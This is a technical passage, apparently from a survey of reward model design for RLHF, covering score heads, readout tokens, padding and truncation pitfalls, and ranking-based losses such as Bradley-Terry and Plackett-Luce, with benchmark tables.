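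The experiments on BSR used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true human preferences and trained new models on 51,200 of its choices. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, measured the new models' agreement with ArmoRM's rankings. With the standard loss, agreement on new prompts fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses came from language models absent from the training data. BSR gave the highest agreement in every test. Dividing the gap between the two scores by their size, which removes the effect of scale entirely, did worse than the standard loss.

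On an 8-billion-parameter model trained on high-quality synthetic preference data, BSR was more of a trade-off. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of responses with subtle differences, as the penalty gets stronger:

| Penalty weight | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

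Hard pairs are those where the worse response has the more attractive style, so the shift suggests less reliance on style. It may also explain why a policy trained with the middle setting wrote much shorter responses than one trained with the standard reward model, averaging 1,337 characters or tokens against 2,180. Its length-corrected win rate was slightly higher, at 9.0% against 8.4%. Xie and colleagues got no benefit from BSR on RewardBench, where it averaged 72.2 against 72.3 for the standard loss.

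### Linear heads and their alternatives

A linear head can use only one direction of the hidden state, while a small multilayer head can combine features nonlinearly. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding et al., 2024) compared the two on two backbones and two dataset sizes. Its multilayer head had 1,024 intermediate units, which would mean about 4.2 million parameters at a hidden size of 4,096. The linear head had the better RewardBench average in three of the four cases, by 0.7 to 2.7 points, and the fourth was practically a tie. This makes sense when the backbone is also being trained, because training can adapt the hidden states to suit a linear head.

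Multilayer heads are still in use. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) chose one for the image and video reward model in *You Only Judge Once*, after trying five activation functions, the nonlinear steps between the head's layers.

Another option is to add no head and compute the reward from the language model's probabilities for the response. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that these implicit reward models tend to generalize worse than models with a linear head, even when both use the same backbone, data and loss.

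Some newer designs add structure to the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds it from a sparse set of factors, so only a few contribute to each response's score. On hard RM-Bench pairs, the correlation between score and response length was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for a standard model. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, leave the trained reward model unchanged and add a small second model that refines its scores, with gains of up to 6% on safety tests.

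### Which weights to train

Freezing the backbone and training only the head takes the least compute, but hidden states trained to predict the next word may not separate good responses from bad ones. Training the backbone too can fix that, but gradients passed through a randomly initialized head are poor at first and can damage useful features in the backbone.

Yang and colleagues tested a way of protecting those features. They kept the word-predicting layer beside the score head, with both layers reading the same hidden states, and trained them together:

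$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. In the version that worked best, the second rewards the word-predicting layer for giving the chosen response a high probability, an addition that Anthropic had already used in 2021. A small weight is enough, with α at 0.01, or 0.001 for a linear head. The table gives accuracy in percent for a Gemma 2B backbone, on new comparisons from the training source and on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from a different source:

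| Training pairs | Test | Frozen backbone | Trained backbone | Trained with text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Same source | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 40,000 | Same source | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 400,000 | Same source | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

The frozen model barely improved with fifty times more data, so its hidden states were the limiting factor. With only 8,000 pairs, training the backbone lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment, which is consistent with training having damaged the pretrained features. On a second outside test, however, the frozen and trained models scored about the same (67.6 and 67.7). Adding the text loss improved results in every row, with the largest gains on the unfamiliar source.

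Regularization also helped when reward models chose among responses. When 7-billion-parameter reward models picked the best of up to 405 responses, the regularized model's picks scored about 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the standard model's. The scores came from another reward model of the same size, used in place of human judgement. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) protects the backbone more directly, by penalizing changes to the weights from their starting values.

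Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a middle option between freezing the backbone and training all of it. It freezes each large weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA adapter of rank 64 has 524,288 weights, about 3% of the original's 16.8 million. The score head is new, so it has to be trained in full. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) does this alongside training the adapters.

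The next table lists the settings of four published runs. Yang, Ding and colleagues trained the Gemma, Mistral and Llama models. Haque and colleagues trained the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, and *You Only Judge Once* trained the Molmo2 model.

| Backbone | Weights trained | Epochs | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B | LoRA (rank 32) and head | 2 | 0.00001 | 16 |
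| Llama 3 8B | All | 1 | 0.000002 | 512 |
| Pythia and SmolLM2, 70M to 410M | LoRA and head | 2 | 0.00001 | 16 |
| Molmo2 4B | LoRA (rank 64) and head | 3 | 0.0001 | 64 |

Full training uses the smallest learning rate and one pass through the data, because the model overfits more easily when every weight can change. These runs differ in too many other ways to show whether adapters reduce accuracy.

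Developers also choose between a base model, trained only to predict text, and one already tuned to follow instructions. Most reward models in this section start from an instruction-tuned model, which has already learned the format of a conversation. Hong and colleagues started from base models but fine-tuned them on conversations first, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

### What the backbone passes on

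Preference data covers only a small part of the text a reward model may have to score. On other text, the model's scores depend heavily on how pretraining arranged its hidden states. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

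In earlier work, a Gemma-based model ranked variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model ranked variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The new study used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as success and ability) or communion (such as love and friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did, with medium-sized differences of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

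The same split appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning, so starting from a base model would not avoid it. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on both backbones with identical data and settings. The difference was durable as they varied the source and amount of preference data.

One-word answers are an unusual test, since neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is wrong and ordinary preference data gives little guidance on which to prefer. The study doesn't measure how far a policy trained on these scores would shift in longer responses. Still, many developers could inherit the same bias, because open reward models are built from so few base models and datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly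 or indirectly, or very similar training data.

### Three current recipes

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen3 and Llama backbones. Liu and colleagues used a plain Bradley-Terry loss and put nearly all their effort into the data. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs and selected 26 million of them in two stages.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. People checked a small set of comparisons, using search engines for facts and running code where needed. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it against the human labels. They then searched the unchecked data for similar pairs, taking eight for each pair the model got wrong and fewer for each pair it got right, depending on its confidence. For example, a correct prediction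 at 82% confidence added two pairs. A group of language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. In the second stage, the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked data filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human work.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version averaged 79.3 over seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Even the 0.6-billion version averaged 70.9, about the same as the company's previous 27-billion model. Liu and colleagues also compared several reward models derived from that 27-billion model, and none with a modified loss beat the original on average. They caution that the comparison covers a single model series, but it suggests that better data can matter more than the loss refinements described above.

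*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same basic design for CRISP-RM, which has the narrower purpose of judging whether behaviour suits a particular culture. The researchers turned 1,636 cultural norms into 4,192 questions about social situations in 19 cultures. Several language models answered each question, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the scores into pairs, dropped ties, attached linear heads to Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and trained all the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss.

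On CultureForest, a benchmark from outside the project, choosing the best of 16 answers with the 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for choosing at random. The Skywork model built on a Qwen3 backbone of the same size scored 55.4, slightly worse than chance. The backbone alone therefore doesn't determine how well a reward model performs, and a model that leads general benchmarks can still fail on judgements its training comparisons didn't cover.

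The 4-billion-parameter model in *You Only Judge Once* takes all the candidate responses in one sequence, separated by a special token, and a multilayer head scores each response from the hidden state at its last token. The researchers froze the part of the network that processes images and trained adapters and the head on 436,000 examples, with the responses in random order so that the model wouldn't learn to favour a position. Scoring four responses together was up to 3.9 times faster than scoring them separately, because the model processed the prompt and any video only once.

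On the Molmo2 backbone, accuracy over six benchmarks averaged 64.8 with joint scoring and 54.0 with separate scoring. The gap was smaller on a Qwen3 backbone, at 65.1 against 63.0. With joint scoring, the model can use earlier responses when it scores later ones, so a response's score may depend on what came before it and is no longer fixed for a given prompt and response.

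## Which token the score is read from

The readout determines which hidden state, or average of hidden states, the score head takes as input. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes the hidden state at the EOS token as the usual choice. This is the natural choice because, under the causal mask, only the last position can attend to the complete response.

A score read from a prompt token can't distinguish between two responses to the same prompt. A decoder, the kind of transformer behind current chatbots, computes each token's hidden state from that token and the ones before it, so the prompt tokens have the same hidden states whichever response follows. Responses A and B would therefore get the same score, and the loss would stay at 0.69 (ln 2) however long training went on.

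Encoders, such as Google's BERT, have no causal mask. Every position can draw on every other, so any of them could hold a summary of the text. Designers usually place a special classification token at the start and read the hidden state there, which is convenient because the first position stays the same however long the text is. The reward model in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) works this way. It adds a list *f* of explicit features of the prompt and response to the encoder's summary *h*:

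$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h + \phi \cdot f + \psi \cdot (h \odot f)$$

The last term combines the summary with the features, so a feature can count for more in some texts than in others. Hugging Face's documentation lists the first token, the last token and the mean of all tokens as options.

### Finding the last real token

Software scores responses in batches, and every row of a batch must have the same length. It fills the shorter rows with padding tokens and marks them in an attention mask so that the model ignores them. The last position in a row may be padding, so the code has to find the last real token, as the default code in Lambert's textbook does.

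There are several ways to search, and they agree only when the padding is on the right. Take a text of five tokens in a row of eight positions, numbered from 0 to 7:

| Layout of the row | Correct position | Number of real tokens minus 1 | First padding position minus 1 | Highest position with a real token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 real, 3 padding | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 padding, 5 real | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
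| 2 padding, 5 real, 1 padding | 6 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

With padding on the left, counting the real tokens gives position 4, which holds only the second token of the text. The second method gets the same row right by luck, because it computes 0 − 1 = −1 and Python treats position −1 as the last item in a list. With padding on both sides, the same calculation selects a padding token. Only the third method works for every layout.

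*Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* introduced a method to Hugging Face's library that works with either left or right padding. One model, BioGPT, kept the old counting method until Ting Sun replaced it in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*. With left padding, the old code read a token before the final one and returned wrong scores and a wrong loss without an error message.

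Left padding is hard to avoid in reinforcement learning because the policy has to continue directly from the prompt's last token, with no padding before the response. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They padded on the right to train the reward model and padded prompts on the left for PPO, adjusting the attention mask to match. With the mask adjusted, changing the padding side changed the average score of their largest reward model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, by only about 0.0005.

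### When padding and EOS share a token

Some pretrained models have no separate padding token, so many developers reuse the EOS token as padding. Code that finds padding by its token ID then treats the real EOS token at the end of a response as padding too, and reads the score from the token before it.

Reading the score one token early does little harm if the code does the same in training and in use, since the model learns to give its score at that token. But if the training code finds the position by token ID and the scoring code uses the attention mask, the head can end up reading a position that the loss never trained.

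Some formats also put an EOS token between the prompt and the response. If EOS is also the padding token, code that looks for the first padding token will stop there and read the score at the end of the prompt. All responses to that prompt then get the same score, so the model learns nothing.

The attention mask avoids this confusion because it records where the software added padding, whatever token it used. *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, another change to Hugging Face's library, switched a padding check to the mask. The old check had produced false warnings for Qwen3 models, whose padding token has the same ID as another special token.

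Using the same token for padding and EOS can also damage the policy. Supervised fine-tuning normally leaves padding out of the loss, so it would leave out EOS as well, and the model would not learn to stop. Huang and colleagues warn that such a model often keeps writing past the end of its summary. They used a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries with EOS.

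### Responses that are cut off

Reward models have a maximum input length, and the score depends on which end of a longer text the software cuts. If it cuts from the right, the end of the response is lost and the head computes the score from a token in the middle of a sentence. Cutting from the left keeps the response but removes the start of the prompt.

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared left and right padding and truncation on Meta's LLaMA-7B with a 512-token limit. Right padding with left truncation was the most accurate combination on all their test sets. Switching to right truncation gave the worst results on conversations from the training source. Switching to left padding made little difference on those conversations but clearly lowered accuracy on two test sets from other sources. The researchers suggest that right padding is closer to how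 LLaMA was pretrained.

A third option is to shorten only the prompt, at a natural break. The summarization work does this by removing the last paragraph from prompts over 512 tokens. One post shrank from 519 tokens to 449 this way and still ended with a complete sentence.

During reinforcement learning, a response can also lack an EOS token because the policy never produced one. Huang and colleagues had the policy generate exactly 53 tokens per response, and their software replaced everything after the first EOS token with padding. A response with no EOS token got a fixed reward of -1 instead of the reward model's score.

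The fixed reward is necessary because the reward model has no meaningful score for an unfinished response. Its loss applies only at the EOS token, and nothing in training controls what the head would output elsewhere. When Huang and colleagues applied the head to every token, the outputs before EOS were almost always negative, for every policy and reward model they examined. They print one summary that ends "leave me alone?", with these outputs for its last five tokens:

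| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the score head | -4.63 | -3.93 | -1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Only the 0.65 is a valid score. The low numbers before it don't mean that the early words were bad, and getting meaningful rewards for individual tokens requires additional methods. If an indexing mistake caused the score in this table to be read one token too early, it would be 0.41 lower. Two tokens too early, it would be 2.48 lower.

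The fixed reward also encourages the policy to finish within the limit. If response A ran past it, A would get -1 instead of 2.0. But -1 is a penalty only for responses that would otherwise have scored higher. In another example from the same paper, a complete summary by the fine-tuned model scored -3.4, so the policy would have received a higher reward, -1, for leaving that summary unfinished. The constant therefore has to suit the range of the scores. Huang and colleagues had first shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

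### Does an end token help?

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it is worth adding a token just to mark the end of a text. They appended a special token to every text, read the score there, and compared these models with others that had no such token. They reused the token that normally marks the start of a sequence, though they note that many others would have worked.

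The end token improved performance on every dataset Anthropic tried, whether or not Anthropic had trained the model on millions of public comparisons before the main preference data.

They offer two explanations. First, one or two more words can reverse the meaning of a statement, as when "I would recommend this" continues with "to nobody", so it helps to have an end token that marks the text as complete. Second, without an end token, the model has to infer whether the text is over at each plausible stopping point and have a score available at all of them, instead of only at the end token.

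Cheng and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained LLaMA-7B on about 91,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and compared four readouts: the last token of the text, an EOS token after it, the average of all hidden states, and the maximum of each entry across all hidden states. The last token of the text was the most accurate throughout training. The EOS token was clearly less accurate, and the maximum was the worst.

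These experiments make nearly the same comparison. Under the causal mask, adding an EOS token can't affect the hidden state of the token before it, so Cheng's last-token model corresponds to Anthropic's model without an end token. The results therefore disagree, and the disagreement must come from a difference in models or training.

Cheng and colleagues think the reason is that LLaMA's pretraining included no EOS token and that their preference data was too small for the model to learn what the token meant. The amounts of training fit this explanation. Anthropic's extra stage used 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. With two texts per pair, a model trained on all three sources processed the end token about 16.6 million times. Cheng's model processed its EOS token about 182,000 times, roughly one ninetieth as often.

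But that can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's end token also helped without the extra stage. Anthropic's choice of a start-of-sequence token may have mattered, because that token normally appears throughout pretraining and its models probably already had a useful representation of it. Anthropic also trained its models to predict the text of the chosen response, which would have trained them to predict where it ended.

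The most likely explanation for the different results is that an end token helps once the model has learned what it means. Neither paper tested this directly by varying how much one backbone was trained with the token before preference training. The problem Cheng and colleagues found should be rarer today, because most reward models start from instruction-tuned models that were trained with a special token at the end of every response. Huang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned on 116,722 summaries that all ended with EOS before they trained a reward model. They suspect that the choice of token matters little as long as there is one, and cite a talk in which Andrej Karpathy mentions that OpenAI's newer systems use a special token just for the reward.

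### Averaging over tokens

An average uses every position, so the score doesn't depend on a single token having gathered all the relevant information. With a decoder, though, averaging over the whole sequence brings the prompt back in. If the prompt has *n* tokens and the response has *m*, the average hidden state is

$$\bar{h} = \frac{n\,\bar{h}_{\text{prompt}} + m\,\bar{h}_{\text{response}}}{n + m}$$

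When the score is read from the average of all hidden states, the prompt's hidden states are the same for both responses. With a 300-token prompt and two 100-token responses, they cancel in the score gap, but only a quarter of the difference between the responses' averages remains. If one response is 200 tokens long instead, the prompt has a weight of 0.60 in that response's average and 0.75 in the other, so it no longer cancels and the score gap depends partly on length. This may be one reason why averaging did worse than the last token for Cheng and colleagues, who included all hidden states.

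Taking the maximum has a similar problem, because a large value in the prompt can hide any difference between the responses. Training also becomes less efficient, since each entry of the vector sends its gradient back to only one token.

Averaging did much better in *You Only Judge Once*, where Yang and colleagues compared ways of representing each response. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six benchmarks of image and video tasks:

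| Readout | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last token | 64.8 |
| Mean of tokens | 64.6 |
| First and last tokens, joined | 63.4 |
| First and last tokens, added | 63.3 |
| Last token subtracted from first | 62.7 |

The difference between the first two rows is too small to matter. One of the six benchmarks has only 240 examples, and changing three answers on it would move the overall average by 0.2 points. Adding the first token made results worse, which makes sense because a decoder's hidden state at that token contains almost nothing about the response. This model reads several responses in one sequence, so the figures may not carry over to models that score each response separately.

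The last token's advantage was clearer in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025). The researchers generated several responses to each prompt with a Llama 2 model, picked the best with a reward model, and used two automated judges to measure how many of the picks were harmful. On Salad-Bench, a set of safety tests, 35.2% of the original model's responses were harmful according to one judge. Picking by the last token lowered this to 17.7%, while picking by the average across tokens raised it to 43.4%. The last token did better in seven of the eight comparisons, and the eighth was close.

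The researchers suspect that averaging brings in too much irrelevant information. It would also fail if a developer simply averaged the outputs of a model trained at the last token. With a linear head, the average of the scores equals the score of the average hidden state:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w \cdot h_t + b) = w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right) + b$$

Either calculation mixes one trained output with many untrained ones. In the "leave me alone?" summary, the 11 outputs that Huang and colleagues print average -3.9, but the valid score is 0.65. A developer who wants to use an average as the score therefore has to train the model with that average too.

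*AdaJudge* (2026) argues against choosing one readout for every task. In a mathematical problem, the correctness of the final answer may decide which response is better, whereas evidence about style and fluency is spread throughout the text. Its model computes one score from the last token, one from the mean and one from a weighted average with learned weights, which can pick out a single bad passage. It then mixes them:

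$$r = g_L s_L + g_M s_M + g_A s_A$$

The weights *g* depend only on the prompt. Suppose the three scores for response A are 2.5, 1.0 and 2.0, and the model gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 because the prompt asks for a calculation. The final score is 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.0. Responses B and C get the same weights, so the model can't raise one response's final score by weighting its three scores differently.

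### Do late words count too much?

A score read from the last token can draw on the whole text, but it may not. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, argues that these models rely too much on the end of the text. Zang examines attention, the mechanism by which each position in a transformer draws information from others, with larger weights for the positions it uses more.

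Zang trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and divided each test sequence (prompt and response) into ten equal parts. When the model chose correctly, attention grew fairly steadily from one part to the next. When it chose wrongly, attention jumped sharply in the later parts. Zang then hid the text in stages, starting from the front. Accuracy stayed about the same at first and fell sharply only after 80% was hidden.

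The shared prompt offers a simpler explanation for much of the second result. Each sequence begins with the prompt, which in this dataset can be a long conversation and is identical for the chosen and rejected responses. Hiding it removes context but none of the words that differ between the two, so accuracy would be expected to fall late even if the model gave every word of the response equal weight. The result does suggest that the model could rank many pairs almost without using the prompt, which is a different weakness. Attention also jumped late in the wrong decisions, but the jump may have been a symptom of difficult pairs rather than the cause of the mistakes.

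The causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so the last position can attend to every earlier one. Zang blames the mask for keeping the model from interacting with earlier tokens, which is incorrect. The mask does prevent a decoder's representation of the prompt from depending on the response, whereas an encoder has no such restriction because its attention runs in both directions.

The proposed repair, interaction distillation, trains the reward model to imitate the attention of an encoder. The encoder is DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, which Zang's method uses after fine-tuning on pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other. It reads the chosen and rejected sequences together, so its attention weights cover four kinds of connection: within each sequence, and from each sequence to the other. The reward model computes its own version of these weights from its hidden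 states in the last layer, ignoring the causal mask for this purpose. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of weights along with the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}$$

η sets the strength of the imitation, and values from 0.4 to 1 gave similar results. The encoder is used only in training, where it adds about 5% to the time per batch. After training, the reward model still scores each response separately, reading the score from the last token.

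Zang tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench for the standard reward model, for InfoRM (the best of the other methods in the comparison), and for interaction distillation:

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.0 | 50.0 | 74.2 | 61.4 |
| InfoRM | 91.5 | 53.1 | 79.1 | 62.9 |
| Interaction distillation | 92.2 | 54.6 | 78.3 | 67.2 |

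The largest gain over both alternatives was in reasoning. With GPT-4o as the judge, policies trained with the new reward model also beat policies trained with the standard one. Excluding ties, they won 61% of comparisons on helpfulness, 66% on harmlessness and 62% on summarization. Many comparisons were ties. On helpfulness, the new policy won 37%, tied 39% and lost 24%.

Removing the loss term for attention within each sequence lowered the win rate by 8.3 points, while removing the term for attention between sequences lowered it by 2.4. This supports Zang's view that reward models can make better use of their input text. It isn't evidence against reading the score from the last token, because the improved model still does that.

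### Reading from several layers

The standard readout takes its hidden state from the last layer only. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) provides some support for this choice. It compared the policy's hidden states for pairs of responses at each layer. Responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, and the difference grew with depth. In the deep layers, responses with more similar hidden states also had closer reward scores.

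Earlier layers may still contain something the last one has lost, especially if its main job is to predict the next word. Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, built a model that both writes text and scores it, with a small reward channel running alongside the language model. At each layer *j*, the channel updates its own vector from the language model's:

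$$h_r^{\,j+1} = \text{Norm}\left(h_r^{\,j} + \text{FFN}(h_p^{\,j}, h_r^{\,j})\right)$$

$h_p$ is the language model's hidden state, and $h_r$ is the reward channel's vector, which has only 256 entries. FFN is a small feed-forward network that takes both vectors as input, and Norm keeps the result at a standard scale. Information flows from the language model into the reward channel but never back, so adding the channel doesn't change the text the model writes.

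The researchers compared this design with ordinary heads on top of the last layer of Llama 3 8B, measuring how closely each agreed with an existing reward model. The reward channel, with 35.7 million parameters, agreed more closely than a four-layer head with 50.3 million, so size doesn't explain its advantage. Changing the channel's width also made little difference, which suggests that the advantage came from access to every layer.

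This advantage may be smaller for an ordinary reward model, because training the backbone can adapt the last layer's hidden states to the score.

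## Turning rankings of several responses into pairs

The Bradley-Terry loss compares two responses at a time, but developers often ask annotators to rank several responses to the same prompt. Annotators have to read and understand the prompt before they can judge any response. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed them four responses at once to spread that reading time over more responses.

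A ranking settles every pair it contains. With *K* responses, the top one beats *K* − 1 others, the next beats *K* − 2, and so on down the list:

$$(K-1) + (K-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

A full ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a full ranking of nine gives 36. Collecting those 36 pairs one at a time would mean showing annotators 72 responses instead of nine. Partial rankings give fewer pairs. Ordering only the top *m* of *K* responses gives *m*(2*K* − *m* − 1)/2 pairs, according to a formula in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019). With four responses, picking the best gives three pairs, and picking the best and the runner-up gives five.

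People can reliably rank only a limited number of texts. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, cite a recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven options. OpenAI asked people to rank up to nine responses for InstructGPT.

### How InstructGPT used its rankings

Ouyang and colleagues gave annotators between four and nine responses per prompt. Annotators first rated each response from 1 to 7 and then put them all in order. The labelling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and OpenAI dropped the tied pairs before training. The loss for one prompt is the average of the ordinary two-response loss over all its pairs:

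$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{i \succ j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The sum runs over every pair in which the annotator placed response *i* above response *j*. Suppose an annotator ranks the three example responses A, B, C from best to worst, and their scores are 2.0, 0.5 and -1.0. The losses are 0.201 for A over B, 0.201 for B over C and 0.049 for A over C, and their average is 0.150.

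Dividing each prompt's total loss by its number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Otherwise, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it has 36 pairs instead of six.

OpenAI also kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one element of a training batch. The network scores each response once, and the software then subtracts the scores within each pair. With nine responses, nine forward passes (runs of the network over a text) cover all 36 pairs. Processing the pairs separately would take 72 passes, because each response belongs to eight pairs. A batch of 64 prompts can contain up to 576 responses and 2,304 comparisons.

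### Why shuffled pairs caused overfitting

Ouyang and colleagues tried shuffling all the pairs from the rankings into one large dataset and training on them like any other comparisons, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

They attribute this to how often the model trains on each response. Their reward models overfitted when trained for more than one epoch, and shuffling the pairs repeats the data within a single epoch. With nine responses per prompt, each response appears in eight pairs scattered through the dataset, so training can update the weights on the same text eight separate times. After a few of these updates, the model may memorize which responses won earlier and predict that they will win again, without learning why they are good.

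Keeping the pairs together prevents this. All eight comparisons involving a response contribute to the same update, and the model predicts all of their outcomes before learning from any of them. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy and loss on new comparisons with this method.

The 36 pairs also contain less information than 36 separate judgements. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, while 36 independent choices could carry 36 bits. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C, so the label for that third pair adds no information.

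### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett-Luce model avoids splitting the ranking and gives a probability to the whole order. It treats ranking as repeated choice. The annotator picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of those left, and continues until only one remains. At each step, the chance of picking a response is its strength (the exponential of its score) divided by the total strength of the responses still available. For the ranking A, B, C this gives

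$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + e^{r_C}}$$

The strengths are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, so the chance of picking A first is 0.786 and the chance of then picking B over C is 0.818. The product is 0.642, and the loss is its negative logarithm, 0.443. For *K* responses, with $r_{(j)}$ as the score of the response in place *j*, the loss is

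$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{r_{(j)}}}{\sum_{t=j}^{K} e^{r_{(t)}}}$$

With two responses, there is only one choice to make and this becomes the Bradley-Terry loss.

Ziegler and colleagues used only the first step. Their annotators picked the best of four responses and left the other three unordered, so the loss has a single term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r_i}}$$

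Here *b* is the index of the response the annotator picked. Researchers call this formula a softmax loss, after the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. The version in Ziegler and colleagues' paper lacks the minus sign, so minimizing it as printed would make the picked response less likely.

The next table shows how several losses push the scores of responses in the ranking A, B, C. A positive push raises a response's score and a negative push lowers it. The last two rows use only one pair from the ranking, and the values for a random opponent are averages over B and C.

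| Method | Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, averaged | 0.150 | 0.077 | 0.000 | -0.077 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.443 | 0.214 | 0.007 | -0.222 |
| Best of three | 0.241 | 0.214 | -0.175 | -0.039 |
| Best against random | 0.125 | 0.115 | -0.091 | -0.024 |
| Best against worst | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.000 | -0.047 |

All pairs and Plackett-Luce change the scores in almost the same proportions. The all-pairs loss is smaller mainly because it is averaged over the three pairs, whose losses add up to 0.451, close to the Plackett-Luce loss of 0.443. The best-of-three loss instead lowers B's score more than C's, because B has the higher score of the two and the loss doesn't use B's second-place rank.

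### What the pairs have in common

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe another process that gives the same Plackett-Luce probabilities. Each response's score gets a random error from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and the annotator sorts the responses by the totals. The difference between two errors follows the logistic distribution that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, so each pair taken from the ranking is a valid Bradley-Terry comparison on its own. For example, the three rankings that place A above B have probabilities of 0.642, 0.143 and 0.032, which add up to the Bradley-Terry probability of about 0.82.

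The pairs are not independent, because each response has the same error in every comparison. If A gets an unlucky error and loses to B, it is also more likely to lose to C. In the example, that chance rises from 4.7% to 8.5%. The all-pairs loss still treats the three results as independent judgements. Independent judgements with these probabilities would produce a cycle about 6% of the time, whereas a ranking can never contain a cycle.

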